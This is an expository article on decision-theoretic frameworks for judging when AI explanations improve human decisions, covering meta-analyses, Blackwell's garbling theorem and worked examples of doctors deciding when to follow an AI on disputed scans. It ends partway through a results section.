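# Decision-theoretic models of when AI explanations improve human decisions

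## The decision an explanation is meant to improve

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on decisions such as whether to order a biopsy or grant a loan. Many of these systems accompany their recommendations with an explanation, meaning information about why or how the model made its prediction. The research field that develops methods for producing such explanations is called explainable AI. Developers add explanations for several reasons, including accountability, but the most practical is to help people tell good advice from bad and therefore make better decisions. Using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, researchers can define this goal exactly and measure how far explanations achieve it.

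So far, explanations have mostly not improved decisions as hoped. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) described a confusing literature in which most papers found explanations no more useful than simpler displays, such as the AI's accuracy or confidence, and in which explanations sometimes led people to trust the AI even when it was wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their meta-analysis covers 74 papers reporting 106 experiments, which yield 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions or measured several outcomes. A summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the three researchers work, gives the same counts of experiments and effects. Later papers sometimes confuse these counts. For example, Guo,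 Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies.

Each effect size is the human-AI pair's performance minus that of whichever did better alone, divided by the standard deviation of performance. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the pairs fell short of complementarity, which means outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy.) The pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Explanations made no significant difference. The average was −0.25 for the 142 effects from conditions with an explanation and −0.21 for the 228 without one, and the intervals overlapped heavily. Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference.

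That comparison is rough because it is between experiments that used different tasks, models and participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made a more direct comparison by pooling experiments in which one group received AI advice with an explanation and a separate group received AI advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect was 0.07 and the interval included zero. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. Explanations do not clearly help experts more. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data on expert dermatologists and found that they did no better with advice and an explanation than with advice alone.

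An average near zero can hide gains in some settings and losses in others. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded which experiments in the same 74 papers told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, the average effect was positive (0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. When they got explanations without feedback, it was clearly negative (−0.31). The difference is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that feedback makes explanations more useful, because only 24 effects fall in the first group and no experiment varied the feedback itself.

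A more basic difficulty is that a null result can have several causes. The explanation may have been poor, people may have misread a good one, or it may be that nothing shown on the screen could have helped with that task. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman says researchers too rarely rule out this last possibility. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a description of the decision itself.

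### What a decision problem contains

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The *state* is the relevant fact that the physician cannot yet see, namely whether the patient has the disease. The *actions* are to order the biopsy or to hold off. Each pair of action and state has a *payoff*. Here a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while holding off scores a fixed value in between, say 0.5, in either case.

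Suppose 30% of such patients have the disease. This is the *prior*, the probability of the state before the physician learns anything about the individual patient. The *expected payoff* of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states. It is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 for the biopsy and 0.5 for holding off, so a physician who knows nothing else should hold off.

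Now the physician looks at a radiograph and sees a shadow. A *signal* is anything a decision-maker observes before acting, and the shadow is one. Suppose it appears in 70% of patients with the disease and in 10% of those without. Bayes' rule converts the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of the state given the signal:

P(disease | shadow) = P(shadow | disease) × P(disease) / P(shadow) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

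The biopsy now has an expected payoff of 0.75, so it is better than holding off. If there had been no shadow, the posterior would have dropped to 12.5% and the physician should still have held off.

Information is valuable only if it changes what someone does, so the payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If holding off were worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, the shadow would raise the probability of disease by the same amount, but the physician should make the same decision she would have made without seeing it.

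A *decision problem* consists of states, actions, payoffs and the joint probability of states and signals. The joint probability is the hardest of these to specify because it requires knowing how often each signal occurs with each state. In practice, this takes a set of past cases where the true state is known.

### Kinds of explanation, and how a confidence value differs

When an AI assists, the signals include the features of the case (the radiograph, the patient's age), the AI's answer and anything else on the screen. Haag sorts the explanations most common in decision support into three kinds. Feature attributions mark which inputs led the model to its answer. In medical imaging they are usually saliency maps, which *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes as assigning importance weights to regions of the image. Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would have changed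 the answer. For example, the model would have answered no if the nodule had been two millimetres smaller. Example-based explanations present similar cases on which the model gave a similar result. Haag found no significant difference in performance between the three, so the disappointing average does not seem to result from researchers choosing the wrong kind.

Large language models have added a fourth kind of explanation, ordinary text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists either to work unaided or to receive diagnoses generated by GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the diagnoses that came with reasoning were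 also correct more often (80% against 75%), so some of the gain may come from better advice. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant on the cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every group. More convincing prose does not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the prediction beat the AI's accuracy. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with texts written to be either extremely or only weakly persuasive.

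Unlike a saliency map, a confidence value such as "80% likely to be correct" bears directly on the state, because it gives a probability that the answer is right. According to Hullman, the usual kind of explanation helps indirectly, by letting a person compare how the model used the features with her own understanding of how features relate to outcomes. She has to work out for herself what the comparison implies about the chance of error.

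*Calibration* is a weaker property of confidence values than it sounds. It requires only that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### A hundred disagreements

A doctor and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question about a set of scans, and the doctor makes the final call. This example covers only the 100 scans on which they disagree, because on the others the final answer is the same whether or not the doctor follows the AI. Because the question is yes-or-no, the doctor is right about each of these scans exactly when the AI is wrong. The doctor scores one point for each correct final answer. Some of the scans are clear and others are blurred, and anyone can tell which are which.

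| Scans | Number | AI right | Doctor right | Better to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 48 | 12 | AI |
| Blurred | 40 | 12 | 28 | Doctor |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | AI |

In this decision, the state is whether the AI or the doctor is right, and the actions are to follow the AI or to keep the doctor's own answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses experiments on AI advice as this same choice between two recommendations.

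Someone who had to pick one policy for the whole pile, without looking at individual scans, would always follow the AI and get 60 right. This is the *rational baseline*: the best expected payoff obtainable by one fixed choice. The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of an ideal Bayesian agent, who sees the signals and knows how they relate to the state. That agent follows the AI on the clear scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, and gets 48 + 28 = 76. The difference, 16 correct answers per hundred disagreements, is the *value of information* of knowing whether a scan is clear. In symbols, with *a* for an action, *v* for a signal and E for an expected value:

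baseline = max over *a* of E[payoff of *a*]

benchmark = average over *v* of (max over *a* of E[payoff of *a* | *v*])

The baseline assumes an agent who picks one action for all cases, while the agent in the benchmark can pick a different action for each signal. The second agent can always take the first agent's action whatever the signal, so the value of information is never negative.

The benchmark is 76 rather than 100 because the agent still makes 24 mistakes. It follows the AI on 12 clear scans where the AI is wrong and overrules it on 12 blurred scans where the AI is right. The agent could not have identified these scans from whether they were clear or blurred. By this standard, a doctor who overrules the AI on a clear scan and turns out to be correct has made a bad decision and been lucky. The benchmark could be higher only if the signal carried more information than whether a scan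 is clear or blurred.

A doctor who scores 68 has captured half of the 16 points and, because she has passed 60, has achieved complementarity. A doctor who scores 55 has done much better than the 40 she would get by always trusting herself, but worse than the 60 she would get by handing every disputed scan to the AI. Her result resembles the average in Vaccaro and colleagues, and even more closely resembles their experiments in which the AI alone outperformed people alone. In those experiments, the human-AI pairs scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone.

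### Why beliefs must average out

Suppose the right probability that the AI is correct is 60% before looking at a scan. After looking, it is 80% if the scan is clear and 30% if it is blurred. If 60% of scans are clear, the average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. This holds for every signal and every correct prior, because the joint probabilities of a state with each possible signal add up to the probability of that state.

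The rule gives a quick check on any display, because an informative signal that raises trust in some cases must lower it in others. If every explanation makes doctors trust the AI more, their prior was wrong or they are updating incorrectly. They may have started out too sceptical, in which case one sentence about the AI's track record would have raised their trust just as well. Or they may be treating the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the AI is reliable.

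It also shows why calibration is not enough. An AI that displayed "60%" beside each of the 100 disputed scans would be perfectly calibrated on them, but the doctor would learn nothing about which scans to hand over. Displaying 80% on the clear scans and 30% on the blurred ones would be equally calibrated and would add 16 correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this with an experiment that held the AI's accuracy at 66%. Participants did better after advice when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

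The 30% is the chance that the AI is right given that the doctor disagrees. It would make no sense as the AI's overall confidence in a yes-or-no answer, since an AI with only 30% confidence in one answer should give the other. An AI might be right on 70% of all blurred scans but only 30% of those where the doctor disagrees, so a confidence value calibrated over all blurred scans can badly mislead in the cases where the doctor has to choose.

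### The order of the questions

Hullman recommends checking whether an explanation could help before testing whether it does. For the scans, the first step is to check that the 16 points exist. If the AI were right equally often on clear and blurred scans, an explanation that helped the doctor tell them apart could not improve her score. Even when the points exist, an ideal agent who already has the case features and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, so such an explanation can help only because real people fall short of that agent.

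The next step is to find out how many of the 16 points the doctor already collects unaided. If some remain, an experiment can show the explanation to some doctors but not others and compare their scores. If the score is disappointing, the next task is to find out why. Doctors may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong scans. The distinction matters in practice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reported on a study of chest imaging in which better-written AI rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept incorrect ones. It makes sense to decide what to display, and on which scans, only after the cause is known.

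## The most an explanation can add

An explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal agent who already sees the case and the AI's answer, even though a saliency map or a paragraph of reasoning seems to carry plenty of information. This follows from a theorem that statisticians have known since the 1950s, and the same reasoning sets an upper limit on how well a person can do with the explanation.

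### Garbled signals

Suppose the AI in the scan example displays a warning when it may be unreliable. The warning comes from software that judges image quality imperfectly, and it appears on 30 of the 40 blurred scans and 6 of the 60 clear ones. Because the warning depends only on image quality, among blurred scans, and among clear ones, it appears equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

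Someone who knew only which scans were blurred could imitate this warning with a random number generator. She would show it with a probability of 75% on blurred scans and 10% on clear ones, and her warnings would be exactly as informative as the software's. This makes the warning a *garbling* of image quality, meaning a signal that someone could produce from another signal, possibly with noise, without any further knowledge of the state. In symbols, with *w* for the warning, *v* for image quality and *s* for the state:

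P(*w* | *s*) = sum over *v* of K(*w* | *v*) × P(*v* | *s*)

K holds the 75% and the 10%. What matters is that K does not depend on *s*.

A doctor who saw the warning but could not judge image quality would face these odds (the fractions are expected counts):

| Display | Scans | AI right | Doctor right | Better to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 36 | 13.8 | 22.2 | Doctor |
| No warning | 64 | 46.2 | 17.8 | AI |

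With her best policy, she gets 22.2 + 46.2 = 68.4 scans right. That is more than the 60 she would get right by always following the AI, but less than the 76 that someone who can see which scans are blurred could get right.

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that garbling can never help, whatever the decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

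1. One signal is a garbling of another.
2. Every strategy that is possible with the garbled signal is also possible with the original.
3. Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the original, whatever her prior and her payoffs.

*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that garbling a signal can only lower the expected payoff or leave it unchanged. This is because someone who has the original signal can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with the garbled one.

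The converse is harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) first shows that a signal which is not a garbling of another makes some strategy possible that the other does not. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, there are then payoffs for which this strategy does better than any strategy the other signal allows. So if neither of two signals is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision, and no ranking of the two holds for every decision.

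### Why the explanation is redundant

Guo and colleagues, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the theorem to AI explanations. Call the case features *x*, the model's prediction *ŷ* and the explanation *z*. Most explanation methods compute *z* from *x* and *ŷ*. An agent who knows *x* and *ŷ* could therefore work out *z* for herself, and seeing it on the screen does not change her posterior:

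P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

With the same posterior, she chooses the same action and gets the same expected payoff. So if R is the rational benchmark for a given set of signals, R(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = R(*x*, *ŷ*). In Blackwell's terms, each set of signals is a garbling of the other, since dropping *z* turns the larger set into the smaller and computing *z* turns it back. The paper's proof covers deterministic explanations, but the result also holds for methods that use random sampling, because a garbling may contain noise.

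In the scan example, the AI is right on 30% of the disputed blurred scans, with or without the warning. An agent who can see the blur should therefore keep the doctor's answer on all 40. Image quality plus the warning gives 76 correct answers, the same as image quality alone.

The same argument implies that the ideal agent gains nothing from the AI, because the prediction is itself a function of the features and so R(*x*, *ŷ*) = R(*x*). But to match this agent, a radiologist would need to know the probability of disease given every possible image, which no person or model does. The result is therefore not an argument against AI advice or explanations.

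If an explanation of this kind improves someone's decisions, it must have helped her use information that was already available to her. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of agents an explanation could help in this way. A *misinformed* agent in effect works from a garbled version of the features, like a doctor who cannot tell a slightly blurred scan from a clear one. A *misoptimizing* agent has the right beliefs but chooses somewhat at random, perhaps because she is short of time.

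A doctor who cannot judge image quality can go from 60 to 68.4 with the warning. A doctor who already sorts the scans by quality gains nothing from it, and she drops from 76 to 68.4 if she relies on it instead of inspecting the images. The theorem's guarantee that extra signals do no harm applies only to an agent who keeps using the old ones.

### Theoretic, independent and contextual value

The *theoretic value* of an explanation is the value of information of the case features, which is 16 for the scans. The *independent value* is the part an ideal agent would gain from the explanation alone, here 68.4 − 60 = 8.4. The *contextual value* is the remaining 7.6, which the agent can get only by also looking at the case.

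The theoretic value is the same for every explanation computed from the same features, whatever the method. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman describes this upper bound as a property of the task. The split, however, depends on the method. A reader can act directly on an explanation with a high independent value. An explanation with a low independent value may still be useful, for example if it outlines a region of the scan that deserves a closer look, but its usefulness then depends on how the reader interprets that region.

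The ceiling limits the final score, not the size of the improvement. A doctor who always trusts herself scores 40. If an explanation raised her score to 76, it would add 36 correct answers, more than twice the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues point out that the improvement can exceed the theoretic value whenever people start below the baseline.

They tried the calculation on MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records. The state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests with age-dependent cut-offs. The signals were a chest radiograph, the prediction of an image model they had fine-tuned for the task, and an explanation. The payoffs were those of the biopsy decision, so the choice was stylised and did not model cardiac care. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline payoff, which leaves a fair amount of room for better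 use of the radiographs.

Guo and colleagues also compared three explanations on this task. Two were the popular feature attribution methods LIME, which fits a simple linear approximation to the model around the case being explained, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. The third showed two similar patients, one for whom the model had predicted the same result and one for whom it had predicted the opposite. The similar patients had a higher independent value than either LIME or SHAP, so an ideal agent with no other information would prefer them. It is less clear whether doctors would do better with them, because Haag's pooled experiments found no significant difference between example-based explanations and feature attributions.

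An earlier version of the paper estimated the value of information for pricing houses. An ideal agent who knew a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material had an average percentage error 24.2 points lower (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 26.1) than one who knew only the overall distribution of prices. A difference this large leaves room for explanations to improve people's decisions in the task.

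### Estimating the ceiling from data

These quantities are hard to estimate from past cases when the cases are images or text, because no two are alike. If every scan counts as its own signal, an agent that knows the past outcomes can match each scan to its right answer. The estimated benchmark is then 100 out of 100, which doesn't show how well the agent would do on a new scan.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by *coarsening*, which means treating similar signals as if they were identical. Their procedure runs as follows:

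1. Split the past cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Group similar explanations into clusters. In their experiments they tried 10 clusters, then 20, and so on up to 100.
3. Take the cases that share an explanation cluster and an AI prediction, and group them further by their features.
4. For each of the resulting feature clusters, estimate the probability of the state from the training set and choose the best action.
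5. Compare the scores on the two sets. Reject any clustering whose training score exceeds its test score by more than a small tolerance (0.01 in the medical example), and keep the one with the highest overall score among the rest.

Because the clusters in the third step are nested, anyone who knows a case's feature cluster also knows its explanation cluster and the AI's prediction. The explanation and the prediction therefore remain garblings of the features, as the theory requires.

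In the scan example, sorting by image quality amounts to using two clusters and gives 76. A single cluster would give 60, and a hundred clusters would give a meaningless 100. Clusters are a garbling of the original images, so they can lose distinctions that matter. A low estimate may mean that an explanation could add little to the task, or only that the clusters were poorly chosen.

This makes the benchmark less of a ceiling. A radiologist looks at whole images, not cluster labels, and could in principle beat a benchmark computed from the labels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a study with people should show them the coarsened signals too. That is feasible for a table of house features but seems much harder with radiographs. For radiographs, the benchmark is better read as an estimate of how well someone could decide using one particular summary of the images.

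Researchers may also be unsure of the payoffs. Doctors, for example, weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a young patient and an old one. When the state is yes-or-no and there are two actions, the payoffs affect the choice only by setting the probability at which the decision-maker should switch from one action to the other. For the scans this threshold is 50%, because a correct answer scores one point whoever gave it. Guo and colleagues calculate the value of a signal at every threshold, using a family of payoff functions that can be combined to produce the payoffs of any decision about a yes-or-no state. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for all such decisions.

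They also propose a worst-case figure, the lowest theoretic value at any threshold from 0 to 1. Over that full range it is always zero, because at the extremes one action is best whatever the signal. Image quality already has no value to a hospital that follows the AI only when it is at least 85% likely to be right, because that probability never exceeds 80%. The worst case becomes informative when researchers restrict it to thresholds someone might reasonably hold.

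### When the bound does not apply

The redundancy result holds only if the explanation is based on information the reader can see. Suppose a warning instead draws on the patient's earlier scans, which the AI has and the doctor does not. If it marked all 28 of the AI's errors among the disputed blurred scans and nothing else, an ideal agent could get all 40 blurred scans right and score 88. A researcher can take cases that look alike to the doctor and compare how often the AI is right with and without the warning. If the rates differ, the warning carries information the doctor does not have. That information may still be too weak to change the decision. If the AI's chance of being right on a blurred scan varied between 20% and 45% depending on the warning, the best choice would still be to keep the doctor's answer.

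Retrieved documents are a common source of outside information. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a factual claim. They saw the claim, the verdict, the AI's certainty and an explanation, and could click to read the evidence the AI had used. The claim does not contain this evidence, so even an ideal agent can learn from it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a comparison of this type, in which participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had seen an explanation. This fits the theory, though the information people call useful may not be the information that improves their decisions.

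The ideal agent knows the joint probabilities, so a record of the AI's accuracy adds nothing for it. It already knows that the AI is right in 80% of disputes over clear scans and 30% of those over blurred ones. A real doctor probably doesn't, and telling her those two figures could raise her performance from 60 to 76 without changing the scans or the ceiling. The record would also be informative to a flawless Bayesian who began unsure how reliable the AI was. The claim that an explanation adds nothing therefore holds only for someone who has nothing left to learn about the AI.

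People can also know things that the model does not. A doctor who has examined the patient has information that is not in the radiograph, so a benchmark computed from the radiograph alone does not limit how well she can do.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* starts from experiments instead of a theorem and reaches a different limit. It argues that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. In its model example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. A person can quickly check the answer by tracing the path with a finger, even though finding a path can take a long time. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem hard to solve even though a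 proposed solution is easy to check.

Most explanations don't work like that. Suppose an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led to its answer. Those phrases may really be positive, and the reader learns nothing from them about the damning last sentence. If the highlights look silly, the answer may still be right, so the reader has to work it out from scratch.

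Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published.

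The maze also shows that Blackwell's theorem ignores the work of extracting information. The path is a garbling, since it comes entirely from a maze that the person can see, and the ideal agent would have no use for it. Yet it is about the best case for explanations that anyone has found, because it saves the person the work of solving the maze.

Guo and colleagues reply that verification is necessary only for someone with no relevant knowledge. A person who has no idea how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the truth cannot judge an explanation, so she needs to be told something like the probability that the answer is correct. Anyone who knows a little can benefit from an explanation even if it doesn't let her verify the answer. Fok and Weld themselves mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung as the reason. A doctor who notices this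 has good reason to trust the diagnosis less, even though she has not verified that the patient is healthy.

Guo and colleagues are right on the logic. The warning in the scan example doesn't verify the AI's answer, since the AI is still right on 13.8 of the 36 scans that carry it, yet a doctor who relies on the warning scores higher than either she or the AI would alone. The warning does act like a crude confidence value, and Fok and Weld think explanations rarely beat that kind of display. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, and suggest that drawing 90% of the path through the maze would still help. This milder claim is more plausible but harder to refute, because one can always say that an explanation that worked must have made checking easier.

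Fok and Weld make one testable prediction. If a maze has three exits and the question is which is closest, they expect that drawing the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit would not produce complementarity, while drawing the shortest paths to all three would. This prediction seems more useful as a guide to design than the general principle. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) applies the theme to large language models and proposes "error verifiability" as one dimension of their quality.

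### Trying explanations on simulated users

The theoretic value can show that a task is worth studying, but it cannot help anyone choose between explanation methods, because it is the same for all of them. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues compare methods by training a machine-learning model, the "agent", on the same information that participants in a study would see. They then measure the agent's accuracy on new cases with and without each explanation.

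They checked the method against people on three tasks. For two of these, they ran their own studies on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 20 participants for each type of display. In one, participants said whether a model's output would rise if a given feature increased. In the other, they tried to detect whether a model had been trained on data whose missing values had been filled in badly. Besides LIME and SHAP, the studies tested GAMs, which are simple enough to display directly because they add up a separate curve for each feature.

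| Task | Display | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The same displays worked for the agent and for people. LIME was far ahead on one task and well behind on the other, which is good evidence that the best explanation method depends on the decision.

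These gains are consistent with the redundancy result. In both tasks each question was about a different model, so the explanation gave information about that model that the features and predictions did not. The redundancy result does apply to the third task, which was to predict the output of a single fixed model. That output is a function of the features, so an ideal agent could get every case right without an explanation. Because the simulated agent had only 1,000 examples to learn from, it got 88.7% right without an explanation, compared with 100% with LIME. A redundant explanation can therefore help an agent that has to learn, much as it can help a person.

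The simulated agent is still a poor stand-in for a person in other ways. Chen and colleagues leave out cognitive biases and warn against treating the agent's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy. The 30-point gap for LIME supports this warning. They recommend acting only on large differences between displays. Simulations also do not always match human results on the ranking they are meant to provide. The appendix to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) mentions an earlier evaluation in which a "student" model learned to imitate a "teacher" model with the help of explanations. Its results differed significantly from those of the accompanying human-subject study.

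## What the person already knows

The theoretic value compares an ideal agent who sees every case with one who sees none. Real people start in between. Almost anyone can tell from a product review whether the reviewer liked the product, so highlighting the telling phrases tells a reader little that is new, even if those phrases would be very informative to someone who saw nothing else. Before testing an explanation, it helps to know how much of the available information people's decisions already reflect.

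### A pilot without explanations

Guo and colleagues, in the paper that defines the theoretic value, recommend starting with a pilot in which participants see the case and the AI's answer but no explanation. The researcher then gives an ideal agent the participants' decisions as its only signal. If *h* is the person's decision, this agent's expected payoff is R(*h*). The *complementary value* is what the case features could still add:

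complementary value = R(*x*) − R(*h*)

A doctor might follow the AI on the 60 clear scans and keep her own answer on the 40 blurred ones. The ideal agent sees only whether she followed the AI, but it can infer from this exactly which scans are clear, so it gets 76 right. The benchmark with the features is also 76, so the complementary value is 0 and an explanation that reveals blur would not help her.

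A second doctor follows the AI on 70% of scans, whether or not they are blurred. Those 70 scans include 42 clear and 28 blurred ones, and the AI is right on 42 of the 70 (33.6 clear and 8.4 blurred), or 60%. It is also right on 60% of the scans where she overrules it, 18 out of 30. The agent therefore can't use her decisions to predict when the AI is right. The agent follows the AI on every scan and gets 60 right, leaving a complementary value of 16.

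She scores only 54, getting 42 right by following the AI and 12 by overruling it. This is 22 points below the benchmark. She could gain 6 of those points by always following the AI, without learning anything about individual scans. Complementary value excludes those 6 points.

Complementary value can also miss much larger problems. A doctor who had the rule backwards, following the AI only on blurred scans, would score 24. Her complementary value would still be 0, because an ideal agent could infer from her decisions which scans were blurred and follow the AI only on the others. A value of 0 shows only that she isn't missing any information. She is misusing the information she has, so a sentence about when the AI is reliable might still help her enormously.

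Pooling decisions from different people can also distort the estimate. If a pilot mixed equal numbers of decisions from the first two doctors without recording who made them, the estimated complementary value would be 11, although the average of the doctors' separate values, 0 and 16, is 8. The agent cannot tell which doctor's decisions to trust, so it loses part of the first doctor's knowledge.

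The same method can measure the value of a particular explanation. The image-quality warning is worth 8.4 on its own. It is worth the same amount to the second doctor, whose decisions add nothing to it, but nothing to the first doctor.

All this assumes that the recorded features include everything the person knows. To test this, Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether an ideal agent does better with the features and the person's decisions than with the features alone. If it does, its performance with both should replace R(*x*) as the benchmark.

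They applied the method to two published experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions contained only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much room for improvement. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when people saw highlighted words chosen by LIME and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews as examples. In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations gave an ideal agent almost nothing beyond what people's decisions already contained, and their measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

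The theory would predict this contrast, but Guo and colleagues made the calculation after the results were known, and there were only two experiments. One result also doesn't fit the theory well. Highlighting *random* words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), so at least part of the gain from highlighting probably didn't depend on which words were marked.

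### Information that decisions leave unused

A researcher who finds room for improvement still needs to know which information people are missing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the unexploited value of a signal *v* as R(*d*, *v*) − R(*d*), where *d* is the decision of an agent, which can be a person, an AI or the two together. A large value means that the agent could do better by taking the signal into account. A small value means that either the signal is irrelevant to the decision or the agent already uses it.

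To estimate this, they train one statistical model to predict the state from the decisions alone and another from the decisions and the signal. They use each model's probabilities to choose the best action in every case, and the estimate is the difference in average payoff between the two models. Its accuracy is limited by how well the models are calibrated.

They tested this on chest radiographs from MIMIC, the hospital records used in the previous section, with radiologists' written reports standing in for human decisions. Five image models each supplied at least 20% of the total available information value that the reports lacked. The reports also added information to every model. A vision transformer was the most informative of the five at every payoff threshold, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

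The stand-in for human decisions is a weak point because software reduced each report to "positive", "uncertain" or "negative", which discards much of what the radiologist wrote. In the biopsy version of the task, where Guo and colleagues also used rules to infer decisions from reports, the complementary value was about 0.12, the same as the theoretic value after rounding. Taken literally, this would mean the reports contained almost nothing useful for the decision. It seems more likely that the conversion lost information, or that the radiologists were not trying to answer the question the researchers later asked.

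A study of deepfakes (videos manipulated by AI) provides better data because participants answered the actual question. Each of the 5,524 participants estimated the probability that a video was fake, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Their first answers contained about 15% of the available information value, the AI's estimates about 65%, and their revised answers only about 30%, so people did not use much of the information in the AI's estimates.

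*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the same data to identify the visual cues people were missing. Of seven cues, a flickering face was the one people used least and the AI used most. Showing people the AI's estimate did little to improve their use of the flicker, so an explanation that pointed it out would be worth testing. However, the analysis covers only labeled cues, and it cannot establish that people could use the flicker once it was pointed out.

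### Explaining the outcome instead of the score

Most feature attributions are not designed to fill such gaps. SHAP, for example, might report that the lack of a fireplace lowered a house's predicted price by $13,300. A person who has already marked the house down for this learns nothing from the figure. Guo and colleagues developed a variant, ILIV-SHAP, that gives credit to features according to how much they help predict the actual outcome beyond what the person's decision already reveals. (ILIV stands for instance-level information value, the value of one particular signal such as a prediction of $135,000.) It works as follows:

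1. Calculate what the model would predict on average if it knew only some of the features.
2. Give that partial prediction to an ideal agent who also has the person's own decision, and calculate the agent's expected payoff.
3. Add one feature and record the change in payoff.
4. Average this change over the different combinations of features to which it could be added.

The resulting scores add up to the value the full prediction has for someone who already knows the person's decision. Calculating them requires data on how people decide without help, which the researchers collected from a separate group.

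They tested the method in a preregistered experiment with 421 participants in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers labelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants could not interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Adding noise to the first AI's inputs made the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first AI could improve people's own estimates more, with a complementary value of 4.6 percentage points of error, against 2.0 for the second.

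Participants saw SHAP values, SHAP values with highlights on the features that scored highly on ILIV-SHAP, or no explanation. The table shows how many percentage points their average error fell after they saw the AI's prediction.

| AI | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

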